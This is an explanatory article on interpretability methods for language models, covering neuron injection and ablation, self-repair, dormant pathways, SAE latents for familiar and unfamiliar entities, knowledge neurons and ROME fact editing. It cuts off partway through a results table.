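With joint dependence, the answer needs both:

| A | B | Correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 | 1 | yes |

Injection switches A on in a run without the name, where both parts are inactive. Ablation switches A off in a run with the name, where both are active. In the redundant system, injection restores the answer and ablation leaves it intact, so A is sufficient but not necessary. In the joint system, injection fails to restore the answer and ablation destroys it, so A is necessary but not sufficient.

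If the experimenter also holds B at 1, as the average activations at X may do in the Obama experiment, switching A on restores the answer in the joint system. The neuron then looks sufficient even though the answer also requires B. The average activations alone restore almost nothing, which matches the joint table's result for B without A. Injecting the neuron without the average activations would show how much of the result depends on the combination.

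Reversing a neuron's sign can produce the opposite mistake, making a part look necessary when the model can do without it. Suppose the answer appears whenever A + B is at least 1, which reproduces the redundant table. When both parts are active, setting A to zero leaves a sum of 1, so the answer still appears. Multiplying A by −3 instead gives −3 + 1 = −2, so the answer disappears.

Real neurons interact in more complicated ways. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) changed individual numbers in the outputs of attention heads, which they also call neurons, to make models perform tasks such as translating English words into French. In Llama 3.2 3B, they examined the 16 neurons that a standard approximation rated as most helpful. Changing some of these alone lowered the score of the correct word. The effects of neurons changed in pairs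 interacted, and the best result came from giving the two neurons different strengths. An experiment that changes one neuron at a time against a fixed background would miss such combinations.

### Backups that start after an ablation

In the redundant table, B is active all along. A network can also have a backup that does more only when the main part fails. McGrath and colleagues found this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output at the last token with its output on a different prompt. Then they measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the token the model had originally preferred.

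After the researchers removed an attention layer in this way, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred token, also lowered it less. These two effects were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score. Earlier researchers had suspected that such repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network, but DeepMind trained this model without dropout.

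A small loss after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a part is unimportant, because the part may contribute a lot when the model is intact. Whether models repair the loss of an entity neuron is unknown. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers at the last token, while an entity neuron is a single channel in an early layer, at the name token. If repair happens there, the effect of zeroing the Obama neuron would understate its usual role, and reversing the neuron might also overwhelm the backup.

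### Switching on an unused pathway

An intervention can also succeed by a route that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, construct an example small enough to check by hand. Their network takes a number $x$ and computes three hidden values, $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$. Its output is

$$0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

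Only $h_3$ carries the signal. The value $h_1$ varies with the input but cannot affect the output, so it is called disconnected. The value $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant.

With an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Suppose a researcher wants the network to behave as if the input were 5, for which the hidden values are (5, 0, 5). Copying $h_3$ from the run with input 5 produces (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. The researcher could instead copy the component along the direction (1, 1, 0), which mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The sum of these two values is 1 in the original run and 5 in the other, so copying the component adds 2 to each. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

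The edit produces exactly the right output without changing $h_3$. A difference in $h_1$, which normally has no effect, pushes $h_2$ to a value it never takes on any input.

Makelov and colleagues report the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. In their test sentences, Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to someone, and the correct completion is "Mary". An optimiser found a direction in the layer 8 MLP that reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Without the disconnected part of that direction, the reduction was 13.5%, and copying all of the layer's activations slightly strengthened the preference. They still found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. In the larger GPT-2 XL, similar edits changed answers to factual prompts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in.

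Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed the optimisation method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They point out that the direction in GPT-2 Small changed the model's choice of name in only about 4% of cases. In the factual experiment, Makelov's team fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it is no surprise that an optimiser can find a direction that produces one particular answer.

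Their central objection is to the test that removes the disconnected part of a direction and checks whether the effect survives. When they apply it to $h_3$, which both sides agree truly carries the signal, the remaining direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). For inputs of 1 and 5, patching along this direction raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the way to 5, so by this test $h_3$ would be an illusion too.

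However, that calculation uses the remaining direction at its reduced length, while patching normally uses a vector of length one. Rescaling the direction to length one brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result. The mixed direction (1, 1, 0) does no worse than $h_3$, keeping 40% of its effect without rescaling and all of it with rescaling. The test cannot distinguish the two in this network, because removing the disconnected part of either leaves a multiple of (0, 2, 1), the combination that determines the output.

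The comparison with the whole layer doesn't depend on this test and better supports Makelov and colleagues' view. If the layer passed on the position of the names, copying all its activations should have had a clear effect. Alternatively, the layer may contain two signals that ordinarily cancel, and the edit may change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible but doubt it is common. Wu and colleagues would welcome it as a discovery about the network's hidden causal structure.

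The exact construction does not carry over to an edit of one whole neuron, because it needs a direction that spans at least two neurons, one whose activation varies with the prompt and another that influences the output. In a single neuron, the activation that varies with the prompt is the same number that multiplies the write vector. Injecting the value that the Obama neuron takes at Obama's name therefore makes the neuron contribute exactly what it contributes in an ordinary run.

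Cancellation can still mislead. Suppose two neurons in the same layer fire together at Obama's name, one adding (1, 2) to the stream and the other adding (−1, −2). In an ordinary run, their contributions cancel. Injecting only the first neuron's activation adds (1, 2) with nothing to offset it, and the answer returns if later layers happen to respond to that pattern. Zeroing that neuron in an ordinary run leaves (−1, −2) in the stream, which might well damage the answer. The neuron would then pass both tests, even though the pair has no effect on ordinary recall.

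Other neurons in the layer are unlikely to cancel the Obama neuron's output exactly, but partial cancellation is more likely. The layer has more than 18,900 neurons writing to a stream of only 3,584 entries, so combinations of other neurons must be able to offset many of the write vectors. Setting every neuron in the layer to its Obama value and comparing the result with the single-neuron injection would show whether the other neurons usually counteract the Obama neuron.

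### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Beyond showing control, many researchers want to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, such as "identify the entity, then look up the attribute". Causal abstraction defines this claim formally. It requires a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's internal states, such that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding state. The usual measure, interchange-intervention accuracy, is the percentage of such changes after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

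Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this requirement rules nothing out if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Under fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs always produce different activations, a suitable map exists between any network and any algorithm. They also trained such maps on language models with random weights, which cannot perform any task, and reached 100% accuracy on the task with Mary and John, so a flexible enough map can apparently perform computation that the network does not.

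This result only slightly weakens the case for single-neuron experiments, because they use hardly any map. The researchers choose a neuron and one of nine strengths, and the model's unchanged weights produce the answer. But the researchers have to assume that individual neurons are the right units to change, which may be false for many entities and models. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, but they found that simpler maps reach perfect accuracy as training progresses. Success with a simple map may therefore reveal something about the network that success with a complicated one would not.

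### Control as evidence about mechanism

The strongest defence of control as evidence builds on this point. Wu and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it predicts the results of interventions. At 100% accuracy, they regard the proposed causal model as faithful to the network under the interventions tested, and they hold that accuracy closer to 100% justifies more confidence. They consider observation alone a worse guide because earlier work found neurons whose activity correlated strongly with a concept but had little or no effect on tasks involving it. Ernst and colleagues likewise describe steering as the most direct link between representation and behaviour.

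In the injection results, success is about 35 times as likely with the entity's own neuron as with another entity's, which is strong evidence against coincidence. But success is about equally likely whether the write vector is a label, a bundle of attributes or one half of a partly cancelling pair, so it isn't evidence for any of these accounts over the others. Choosing between them requires an experiment for which they predict different results.

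Some researchers would accept leaving that choice open. They take the pragmatic view, discussed by Joshi and colleagues, that an interpretability method is worth using if it succeeds on well-chosen test tasks, regardless of which account of the model's internals is correct. Someone who only wants to change a model's answers about Obama may not need to know what the neuron represents. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test predicts success elsewhere only if the test rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. A neuron for the name "Barack Obama" and a neuron for the former president would give the same results on the test questions, but different results on a text about his father, who had the same name.

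### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in another paper titled *Position*, want researchers to state the assumptions under which an intervention supports their causal claim. They take the idea from econometrics, where authors must do the same when they claim a causal effect from data. Their slogan, "Validation is not identification," means that a high score shows an edit worked, but connecting that result to the proposed mechanism requires further assumptions. They ask authors to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the strategy's assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

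None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined has a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discuss them in part. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but this is much weaker evidence because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details.

For activation patching, Lin and Liu list three assumptions:

- the parts under study account for all the causal pathways to the behaviour;
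- patching does not activate a dormant parallel circuit;
- the measure of success reflects the property of interest.

The four claims about a restored answer depend on these assumptions to different degrees. If an injection works through a dormant circuit, the control claim still holds, because the answers change. The storage claim also holds for the whole model, because a dormant circuit could not produce "Michelle" for Obama unless the weights linked the two. The representation claim could fail, because it is about how the model processes ordinary text. The storage and representation claims also require that a correct first token indicates more than a loose association between words.

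Yona and colleagues do not test for dormant circuits. The simplest check would be to run every injection at α = 1, the value that the name itself produces. Even then, later layers could receive an unusual combination of that value and the average activations.

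## Experiments that stay within a feature's natural range

Nobody seems to have published separate results for entity neurons at α = 1, their natural value. The closest evidence comes from SAE latents that respond to whether a name is familiar. Large changes to one of these latents strongly affect whether a model answers a question or declines, but changes within its natural range have little effect.

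### Latents for known and unknown names

Each feature an SAE learns, called a latent, corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, and its activation measures how much of that direction the stream contains. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Javier Ferrando and three colleagues searched the latents of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for ones that indicate whether the model can recall facts about an entity.

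The researchers took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. "Known" therefore describes what this model can recall, not how famous the entity is. The researchers acknowledge that lucky guesses put some entities in the wrong group.

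They then gave each latent a separation score,

$$s_{\text{unknown}} = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}},$$

where each $f$ is the share of entities in that group for which the latent is active at the last token of the name. A latent that is active for 70% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones would score 0.6. Because they wanted a latent that works for every type of entity, the researchers compared latents by their lowest score across the four types and picked the best. Reversing the subtraction gave them a latent for known entities. The unknown-entity latent fires on "Michael Joordan" and on a nonexistent Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", while the known-entity latent fires on Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine".

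To test whether these latents affect behaviour, Ferrando's team used the chat version of the model, which sometimes declines to answer questions about people it doesn't recognize. They added a multiple of a latent's direction to the stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's turn. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model decline almost every question about unknown entities, as well as a question about LeBron James's birthplace. Adding the known-entity direction made it give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player about whom it otherwise declined to answer.

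The added vector was about twice as long as the stream. If the two are at right angles, the original stream makes up only a fifth of the squared length of their sum, since 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, so later layers receive mostly the added vector.

The team avoided this problem in another experiment by editing the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. Refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence that the direction matters in ordinary processing, because nothing pushes the stream to an extreme value. However, the edit applies to every layer and token and erases anything else the model writes along that direction, so it does not isolate the latent's response to a name.

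The researchers also found one way the latents might work. Some later attention heads carry an entity's attributes from its name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to the name when the entity is known. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced this attention even for known entities.

### Known-entity features in Claude

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model responds to a user, features for declining to answer are active by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, and features for known entities suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name unfamiliar to the model, it replies that it can find no such sports figure. When the researchers activated the known-entity features, the model named a seemingly random sport instead.

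A similar error can occur without any intervention. Claude credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper he did not write. Some known-entity features were weakly active at his name, and suppressing them strongly enough led the model to decline to answer. The likely explanation is that his name was familiar enough to weaken the model's tendency to decline, but the model couldn't retrieve a paper of his. A familiarity signal can therefore change whether a model answers, even if the signal doesn't supply a correct answer.

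Contrary to expectation, activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make the model decline to answer about Michael Jordan. The researchers also had to set features well above their values on the original prompts to get interesting effects, and they took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### Association, control, sufficiency and use

Che and Li tested Ferrando's two latents at values that occur on real prompts. They separate four claims about a feature and a behaviour:

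- **Association:** the feature takes different values on inputs that differ in the behaviour.
- **Control:** changing the feature changes the behaviour.
- **Sufficiency:** the feature's natural values are enough to reproduce the behaviour.
- **Use:** the model's own computation of the behaviour depends on the feature.

"Control" has the same meaning here as in the control claim about a restored answer. Use is one requirement of the representation claim, because a neuron cannot stand for an entity in the model's processing if that processing does not use the neuron.

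The behaviour studied is knowledge abstention, where the model gives no real answer because it expresses uncertainty, claims to be unable to answer, declines, or rejects the question's premise. A language model classified the replies. In an earlier check against two people's labels for 574 replies, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.94.

Both latents passed the test of association on entities that were not used to choose them. The known-entity latent had an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity latent had 0.745. AUROC is the chance that a latent ranks a random known entity and a random unknown one in the right order, so guessing would score 0.5.

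The control result also replicated. Steering with the unknown-entity latent, at the lower end of the published strengths, raised abstention on 400 questions from 33.0% to 79.0%. The original method for detecting refusals, which searches for stock phrases, gives 92.3% instead of 79.0% for the same replies, so a good part of the published near-100% effect is due to the scoring.

### One latent at two strengths

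For the next experiment, Che and Li wrote 400 new questions about unknown entities and set the unknown-entity latent to a fixed value at the last token of the name. Without any edit, the latent's value on these questions ranged from −8.0 to 31.7, with a median of 4.8. The two fixed values were 15.5, which is inside this range and close to the 95th percentile, and 117.8, which the published steering produces.

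| Setting of the latent | Questions on which the model abstained, of 400 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 148 (37.0%) | |
| 15.5 | 154 (38.5%) | +1.5 points |
| 117.8 | 196 (49.0%) | +12.0 points |

The 95% interval for the change at 15.5 runs from −1.2 to 4.2 points, so the natural value may have no effect at all.

The like-for-like comparison for this 1.5 points is 12 points, not the 46 from steering. Steering adds the direction at the name and at the tokens after it, whereas this experiment changes only the last token of the name. Most of the published effect seems to depend on editing the tokens after the name, where the experimenter is no longer changing the latent's response to the name.

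Che and Li suggest that dormant pathways might explain the difference, but their figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the latent has a weak effect at every strength. The high setting moves the latent about 112 units above its median and adds 12 points, or roughly 0.11 points per unit. At that rate, the natural setting, which moves it about 10.7 units, would add 1.1 points, close to the observed 1.5. Testing several settings between 15.5 and 117.8 would show whether the effect grows steadily or jumps. Under either explanation, the latent varies too little on ordinary questions to explain much of the model's abstention.

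### A common name and a rare alias

The other experiment on a single latent uses a natural difference between prompts. A question can call the same video game "Battlefield Play4Free" or "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, the model was 11.2 points more accurate with the common name, and common names also increase the known-entity latent's activation. If the common name improves accuracy through this latent, setting the latent to its common-name value on the rare-name prompt should improve accuracy too.

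It did not. Accuracy changed by −0.2 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 1.6. Copying the whole residual stream at the same token raised accuracy by 10.6 points, nearly the full advantage. The information the model needs to answer is therefore present at the last token of the common name by that layer, but this latent doesn't carry it.

Both prompts ask about the same entity and have the same correct answer, so a difference in accuracy can't be due to one entity being harder than another. The full-stream copy also rules out the possibility that the latent failed because the researchers edited the wrong token or layer.

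### Installation, removal and rescue

To measure sufficiency and use, Che and Li work with pairs of prompts. One prompt of each pair, $c_1$, shows more of the behaviour, and the other, $c_0$, shows less. In the entity experiments, $c_1$ asks about an unknown entity and $c_0$ asks the same type of question about a known one. The feature's natural values on the two prompts are $Z_1$ and $Z_0$. With $Y(c, z)$ for the average behaviour on prompts $c$ when the feature has value $z$, the natural contrast is

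$$\Delta = Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0).$$

Installation gives the known-entity prompt the feature value from the unknown-entity prompt, and removal does the reverse. Both ratios are fractions of the natural contrast:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)}{\Delta}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_1, Z_0)}{\Delta}.$$

A value of 1 for installation means the feature alone reproduces the whole difference in behaviour, and a value of 1 for removal means the difference disappears without the feature's usual value.

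Rescue starts with an edit earlier in the model that changes both the feature and the behaviour. The researchers leave this edit in place, restore the feature to its natural value further on, and measure how much of the behaviour returns. With $Y_U$ for the behaviour under the early edit and $Y_{U+R}$ for the behaviour after restoration,

$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{Y_{U+R} - Y_U}{Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y_U}.$$

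They measure a feature's sufficiency by the effect of installing it, and its use by the larger of the effects of removal and rescue. Taking the larger makes sense because removal can miss a feature's contribution when other features can make up for its loss, and rescue can miss it when the feature has to act together with others.

Besides single latents, the researchers tested a direction found by subtracting the average stream for known entities from the average for unknown ones. They call it dense because it can involve every entry of the stream. The raw counts for Gemma show how the ratios work. Across 148 pairs of questions, the model abstained on 45 of the known-entity questions and 86 of the unknown-entity ones, a contrast of 41.

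1. After installation, it abstained on 56 of the known-entity questions, so $\rho_{\text{install}}$ = (56 − 45) / 41 = 0.27.
2. After removal, it abstained on 61 of the unknown-entity questions, so $\rho_{\text{remove}}$ = (86 − 61) / 41 = 0.61.
3. An edit at layer 8 reduced abstention on the unknown-entity questions from 86 to 64, and restoring the direction at layer 15 brought it back only to 66, so $\rho_{\text{rescue}}$ = (66 − 64) / (86 − 64) = 0.09.

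The results for all the features are as follows. The researchers did not run rescue for the two latents.

| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | |
| Dense direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Dense direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Grammatical-agreement set, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

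#### The two latents

When the researchers installed the unknown-entity latent's value, 13 questions changed from an answer to abstention and 8 changed the other way. The net change of 5, divided by the contrast of 41, gives the 0.12. The intervals for all four latents include zero, but they are wide, and the one for the 0.12 runs from −0.10 to 0.34. The experiment therefore shows that this latent carries less than half of the difference between known and unknown entities, but the data are compatible with it carrying a quarter.

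A small effect is unsurprising because the latent varies so little. Its average value was only 4.6 units higher on the unknown-entity questions than on the matched known-entity questions, a difference of less than one standard deviation.

#### The dense directions

Familiarity might still matter even if no single latent captures it, and the dense directions give some support to this. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing the direction's natural value reproduced 89% of the contrast, but removing it eliminated only 7%, which resembles the redundant system described earlier. Gemma had the opposite pattern and looks more like the joint system.

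Someone who ran only installation would conclude that the direction is central in Llama and minor in Gemma, and someone who ran only removal would conclude the reverse. Self-repair might also make removal and rescue understate what the directions do. The edits apply to one token at one layer, and the model may already have copied the information elsewhere.

#### Grammatical agreement

Low scores would mean little if no feature could score highly, but the grammatical-agreement set did, and so did a refusal direction that clearly changed behaviour at natural values. The agreement set comes from an earlier study, which picked out 147 SAE features that help Pythia-70M, a very small model, choose "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Che and Li tested the set on 232 pairs built from new nouns, because the published test sentences reused the vocabulary from which the features had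 been chosen.

The behaviour here is the singular verb's score minus the plural verb's score. This difference averages −3.21 after plural subjects and 4.10 after singular ones. Installing the singular values after a plural subject raised the difference to 3.71, which is 95% of the way from the plural average to the singular one. Removal had an equally large effect. Random sets of the same size that fire about as often shifted the difference by only 0.28 to 0.65.

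This intervention is much larger than changing one latent, though. It sets 147 features at six points in a model with only six layers, for a choice between two verb forms. The test can be passed, but no single latent or neuron has passed it in these experiments.

The results on the agreement set also depend on how the experimenter writes a value into the model. An SAE uses one set of weights to read a latent's value from the stream and another to represent its contribution. If a researcher adds the contribution for a chosen value, the SAE may therefore read back a different one. Che and Li also searched for a change to the stream that makes the SAE read back almost exactly the chosen value. With this method, installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56. A more accurate reading did not reproduce the behaviour better because later layers respond to the stream itself, not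 to the SAE's reading of it.

### Detecting a made-up name without acting on it

Two other studies found features that could separate familiar from unfamiliar names but did not give the expected control. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) put 50 questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. A simple classifier trained on the stream separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards, and a single neuron in layer 15 separated them with 88% accuracy.

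Yet silencing the 500 neurons in that layer that best separated the groups didn't change the model's behaviour. One SAE feature fired on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but multiplying it by up to 50 didn't change the model's refusals. Adding the average difference between invented and real entities to the stream even made the model invent more answers.

A classifier could separate real names from invented ones perfectly just by detecting odd spelling, because invented names often look invented. Galeone and colleagues reply that one attention head also separates obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the model represents more than spelling. The failure of the SAE feature doesn't contradict Ferrando's steering result, because it is a different feature and is in layer 22 of 26, where the model may have little computation left that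 could respond to it.

The study's main measurement, the cosine between a "detection" direction and a "refusal" direction, is less convincing than these experiments. The cosine is 1 if the two directions point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers found 0.12 in Gemma and 0.12 to 0.20 across four models, and concluded that the models represent uncertainty and produce refusals along nearly separate directions.

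They built both directions from the model's output weights for short lists of words, and the lists overlap. "I" counts positively in both and "The" counts negatively in both, while "It" counts positively for detection and negatively for refusal. Suppose that the weights for different words are unrelated and equally long. Detection uses ten words with weights of ±1/5, and refusal uses eight with weights of ±1/4. Two of the shared words contribute 1/20 each and the third contributes −1/20, so the cosine is

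$$\frac{1/20}{\sqrt{10}/5 \times \sqrt{8}/4} \approx 0.11.$$

The choice of words alone therefore predicts Gemma's value almost exactly. It would also explain why the value is similar in several models and barely changes with instruction tuning. A direction taken from activations avoids the overlap and has a cosine of −0.06 with refusal. This result supports the gap between detection and refusal, but not the claim of a small, reproducible alignment.

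Adding the word-based detection direction reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40%, so the claim that detection fails to give control is not true of both directions. Galeone and colleagues themselves conclude that the cosine does not predict how well a direction will steer.

The other study, Vicentino's *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated Ferrando's search in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model. The best latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.814, but steering with it didn't help the model refuse at the right times.

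Vicentino's audit of the answers found that removing 200 features together made the model fabricate more. For known entities, the share of wrong answers rose from 62% to 77%, and the share of correct ones fell from 8% to zero. The intervention had looked successful because its effect was four to eight standard deviations away from that of removing random sets, but this was not evidence of better-calibrated refusals. A score should therefore be checked against what the model writes, although this experiment had little correct recall to damage, with only 8% of answers correct at the start.

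### What carries over to entity neurons

Familiarity latents affect whether the model answers, while entity neurons affect which answer it gives. The latents are in layers 13 and 15 of Gemma, after the model has done considerable processing of the name, while nearly all the entity neurons in Qwen2.5-7B are in layers 0 to 5. So the latents' failure is no reason to expect entity neurons to fail.

There is some reason to expect entity neurons to do better than the unknown-entity latent in these experiments. The search for entity neurons favours activations many standard deviations from the usual level, so their activation should often differ greatly between a prompt with the name and one without it. The unknown-entity latent changed by less than one standard deviation between matched questions, so it could have had little effect.

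The need to report natural values separately does carry over. Yona and colleagues tried multipliers up to 200 and kept the best one, and large settings are also common in other work. *MoRFI* (2026) used SAE latents to recover knowledge in fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. For the four latents it lists, the best settings moved the model's activations 1.9 to 3.9 times as far as the average shift from fine-tuning.

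Experiments on neurons can keep each activation within its natural range. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) does this by setting groups of neurons associated with psychological concepts to the 1st or 99th percentile of their activations over a dataset. However, ordinary text may never put a whole group at its 99th percentile at once. Setting a single entity neuron avoids this problem. It also avoids the SAE's problem with writing values, because the model itself multiplies a neuron's activation by its write vector.

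The published injection results already allow a rough calculation. The entity's neuron restored 69 of the 109 answers and the average activations alone restored 2, so in Che and Li's terms the installation ratio is

$$\frac{69 - 2}{109 - 2} \approx 0.63,$$

but with the most favourable setting for each entity in place of the natural value. The ratio at α = 1 is probably lower, and it could be much lower. If it stays near 0.63, the neurons' natural values are enough to restore most of these answers. If it falls close to zero, the control claim survives, but injection no longer supports the idea that the neurons identify entities in ordinary processing.

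Testing the effect of removing the neuron's signal requires a gentler ablation than reversing its sign. A researcher could leave the name in the prompt, set the neuron to its average over many entities or to its value when the prompt names someone else, and check whether the model still gives the correct answer.

The alias experiment would also work well here. "Renegade" was Obama's Secret Service code name. If a model answers questions about Barack Obama but fails when the prompt uses the code name instead, a researcher could copy neuron 10,941's value from the prompt with his real name into the one with the code name, then copy the full stream for comparison. If the neuron alone recovers most of what the full stream recovers, it carries much of what the familiar name contributes. If only the full stream works, identifying Obama also depends on other parts of the model.

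## Attempts to locate and edit stored facts

Injection doesn't change a model's weights, so at best it shows that the facts are somewhere in them. In an older line of work, researchers try to locate the facts. They find the part of a model that seems responsible for a fact, change it, and take a successful change as evidence that this part held the fact. Barez and colleagues call the combination of localisation and intervention an established pipeline, but many results since 2023 count against inferring where a fact was stored from a successful change.

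### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored the MLP neurons at the blank. If $\bar w$ is a neuron's usual activation, and $P(w)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron is at $w$, the score is

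$$\bar w \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w)\, d\alpha = P(\bar w) - P(0).$$

The left side is the paper's formula, which adds up the changes in the answer's probability as the neuron's activation rises in small steps from zero to its usual value. Because only one neuron changes, this sum equals the right side, which is the drop in the answer's probability when that neuron is set to zero. If the answer has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.15.

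For each fact, the researchers kept the neurons that scored highly on most rewordings of the prompt. They adjusted the share of rewordings required until each relation, such as "capital of", averaged between two and five neurons per fact. The overall average of 4.13 neurons per fact therefore largely reflects the search settings rather than a property of BERT.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen only for being strongly active had almost no effect. The 29% is a relative change, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43, and the correct answer might well remain the model's first choice. The suppression test is also not very independent, because the score used to choose the neurons already measures the effect of setting a neuron to zero.

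A better check used sentences from the web. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 when a sentence mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 when it mentioned only the first half. The neurons evidently respond to something about the fact, or at least about the words that usually express it.

Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts by editing the neurons' write vectors. They subtracted the vector that BERT uses for the old answer and added eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

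This result has a simpler explanation than the neurons having held the old answer. The chosen neurons fire on the prompt, while most random neurons probably do not, so editing a random neuron's write vector would change little. Any neuron active at the blank might carry a new word to the output, even if it had nothing to do with the old one.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) reran the scoring on 20 prompts, in one layer of a model with 3,072 neurons per layer. Eight neurons each ranked among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Setting all of the top 20 to zero at once raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points. The paper compares such neurons to highway signs, which affect where drivers end up but don't contain the destinations.

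According to the formula above, removing any one of these neurons should lower the probability. Either the neurons interact, or the scoring program calculates something slightly different from the formula. The second explanation is likely, because Dai and colleagues needed only 13.3 seconds per fact, far too little time to vary BERT's 36,864 neurons one by one. The new result shows that a high score is poor evidence that a neuron stores a fact, but it covers only 20 prompts and one layer, so it doesn't rule out that some neurons do.

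### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a different method to find where a model recalls a fact. Causal tracing runs the model three times:

1. The model completes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record its activations.
2. They add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer, "Seattle".
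3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one internal state to its value from the first run, and see how much of the answer's probability returns.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

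The researchers proposed that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve properties of the entity at the end of its name, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of these middle layers could store any fact. Tracing alone can't establish this, because a restored state includes whatever earlier layers have already computed. Tracing shows that information about Seattle has reached that point, but it doesn't identify the weights that supplied it.

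To test the proposal, they built an editing method called ROME (rank-one model editing). ROME treats the output weights of one MLP layer as a matrix $W$ that converts a key into a value. The key $k_*$ is the list of neuron activations at the last token of the name, averaged over several contexts. An optimiser then finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, for example that the Space Needle is in Paris. The edited matrix is

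$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, because the fraction then reduces to $v_* - Wk_*$. Other keys receive part of the same change, depending on how similar they are to $k_*$.

Suppose that $C$ has no effect and the Space Needle's key is (3, 4). Another landmark with the key (4, −3) is unaffected, because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. A landmark with the key (3, 0) receives 9/25 (36%) of the change, so the edit may damage the model's answers about it.

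Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. They also tested reworded prompts and checked whether similar entities kept their correct answers. The last column combines the three percentages in a harmonic mean, which is low if any of them is low.

| Method, in GPT-2 XL | New answer wins | New answer wins after rewording | Similar entities keep their answers | Combined |
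|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
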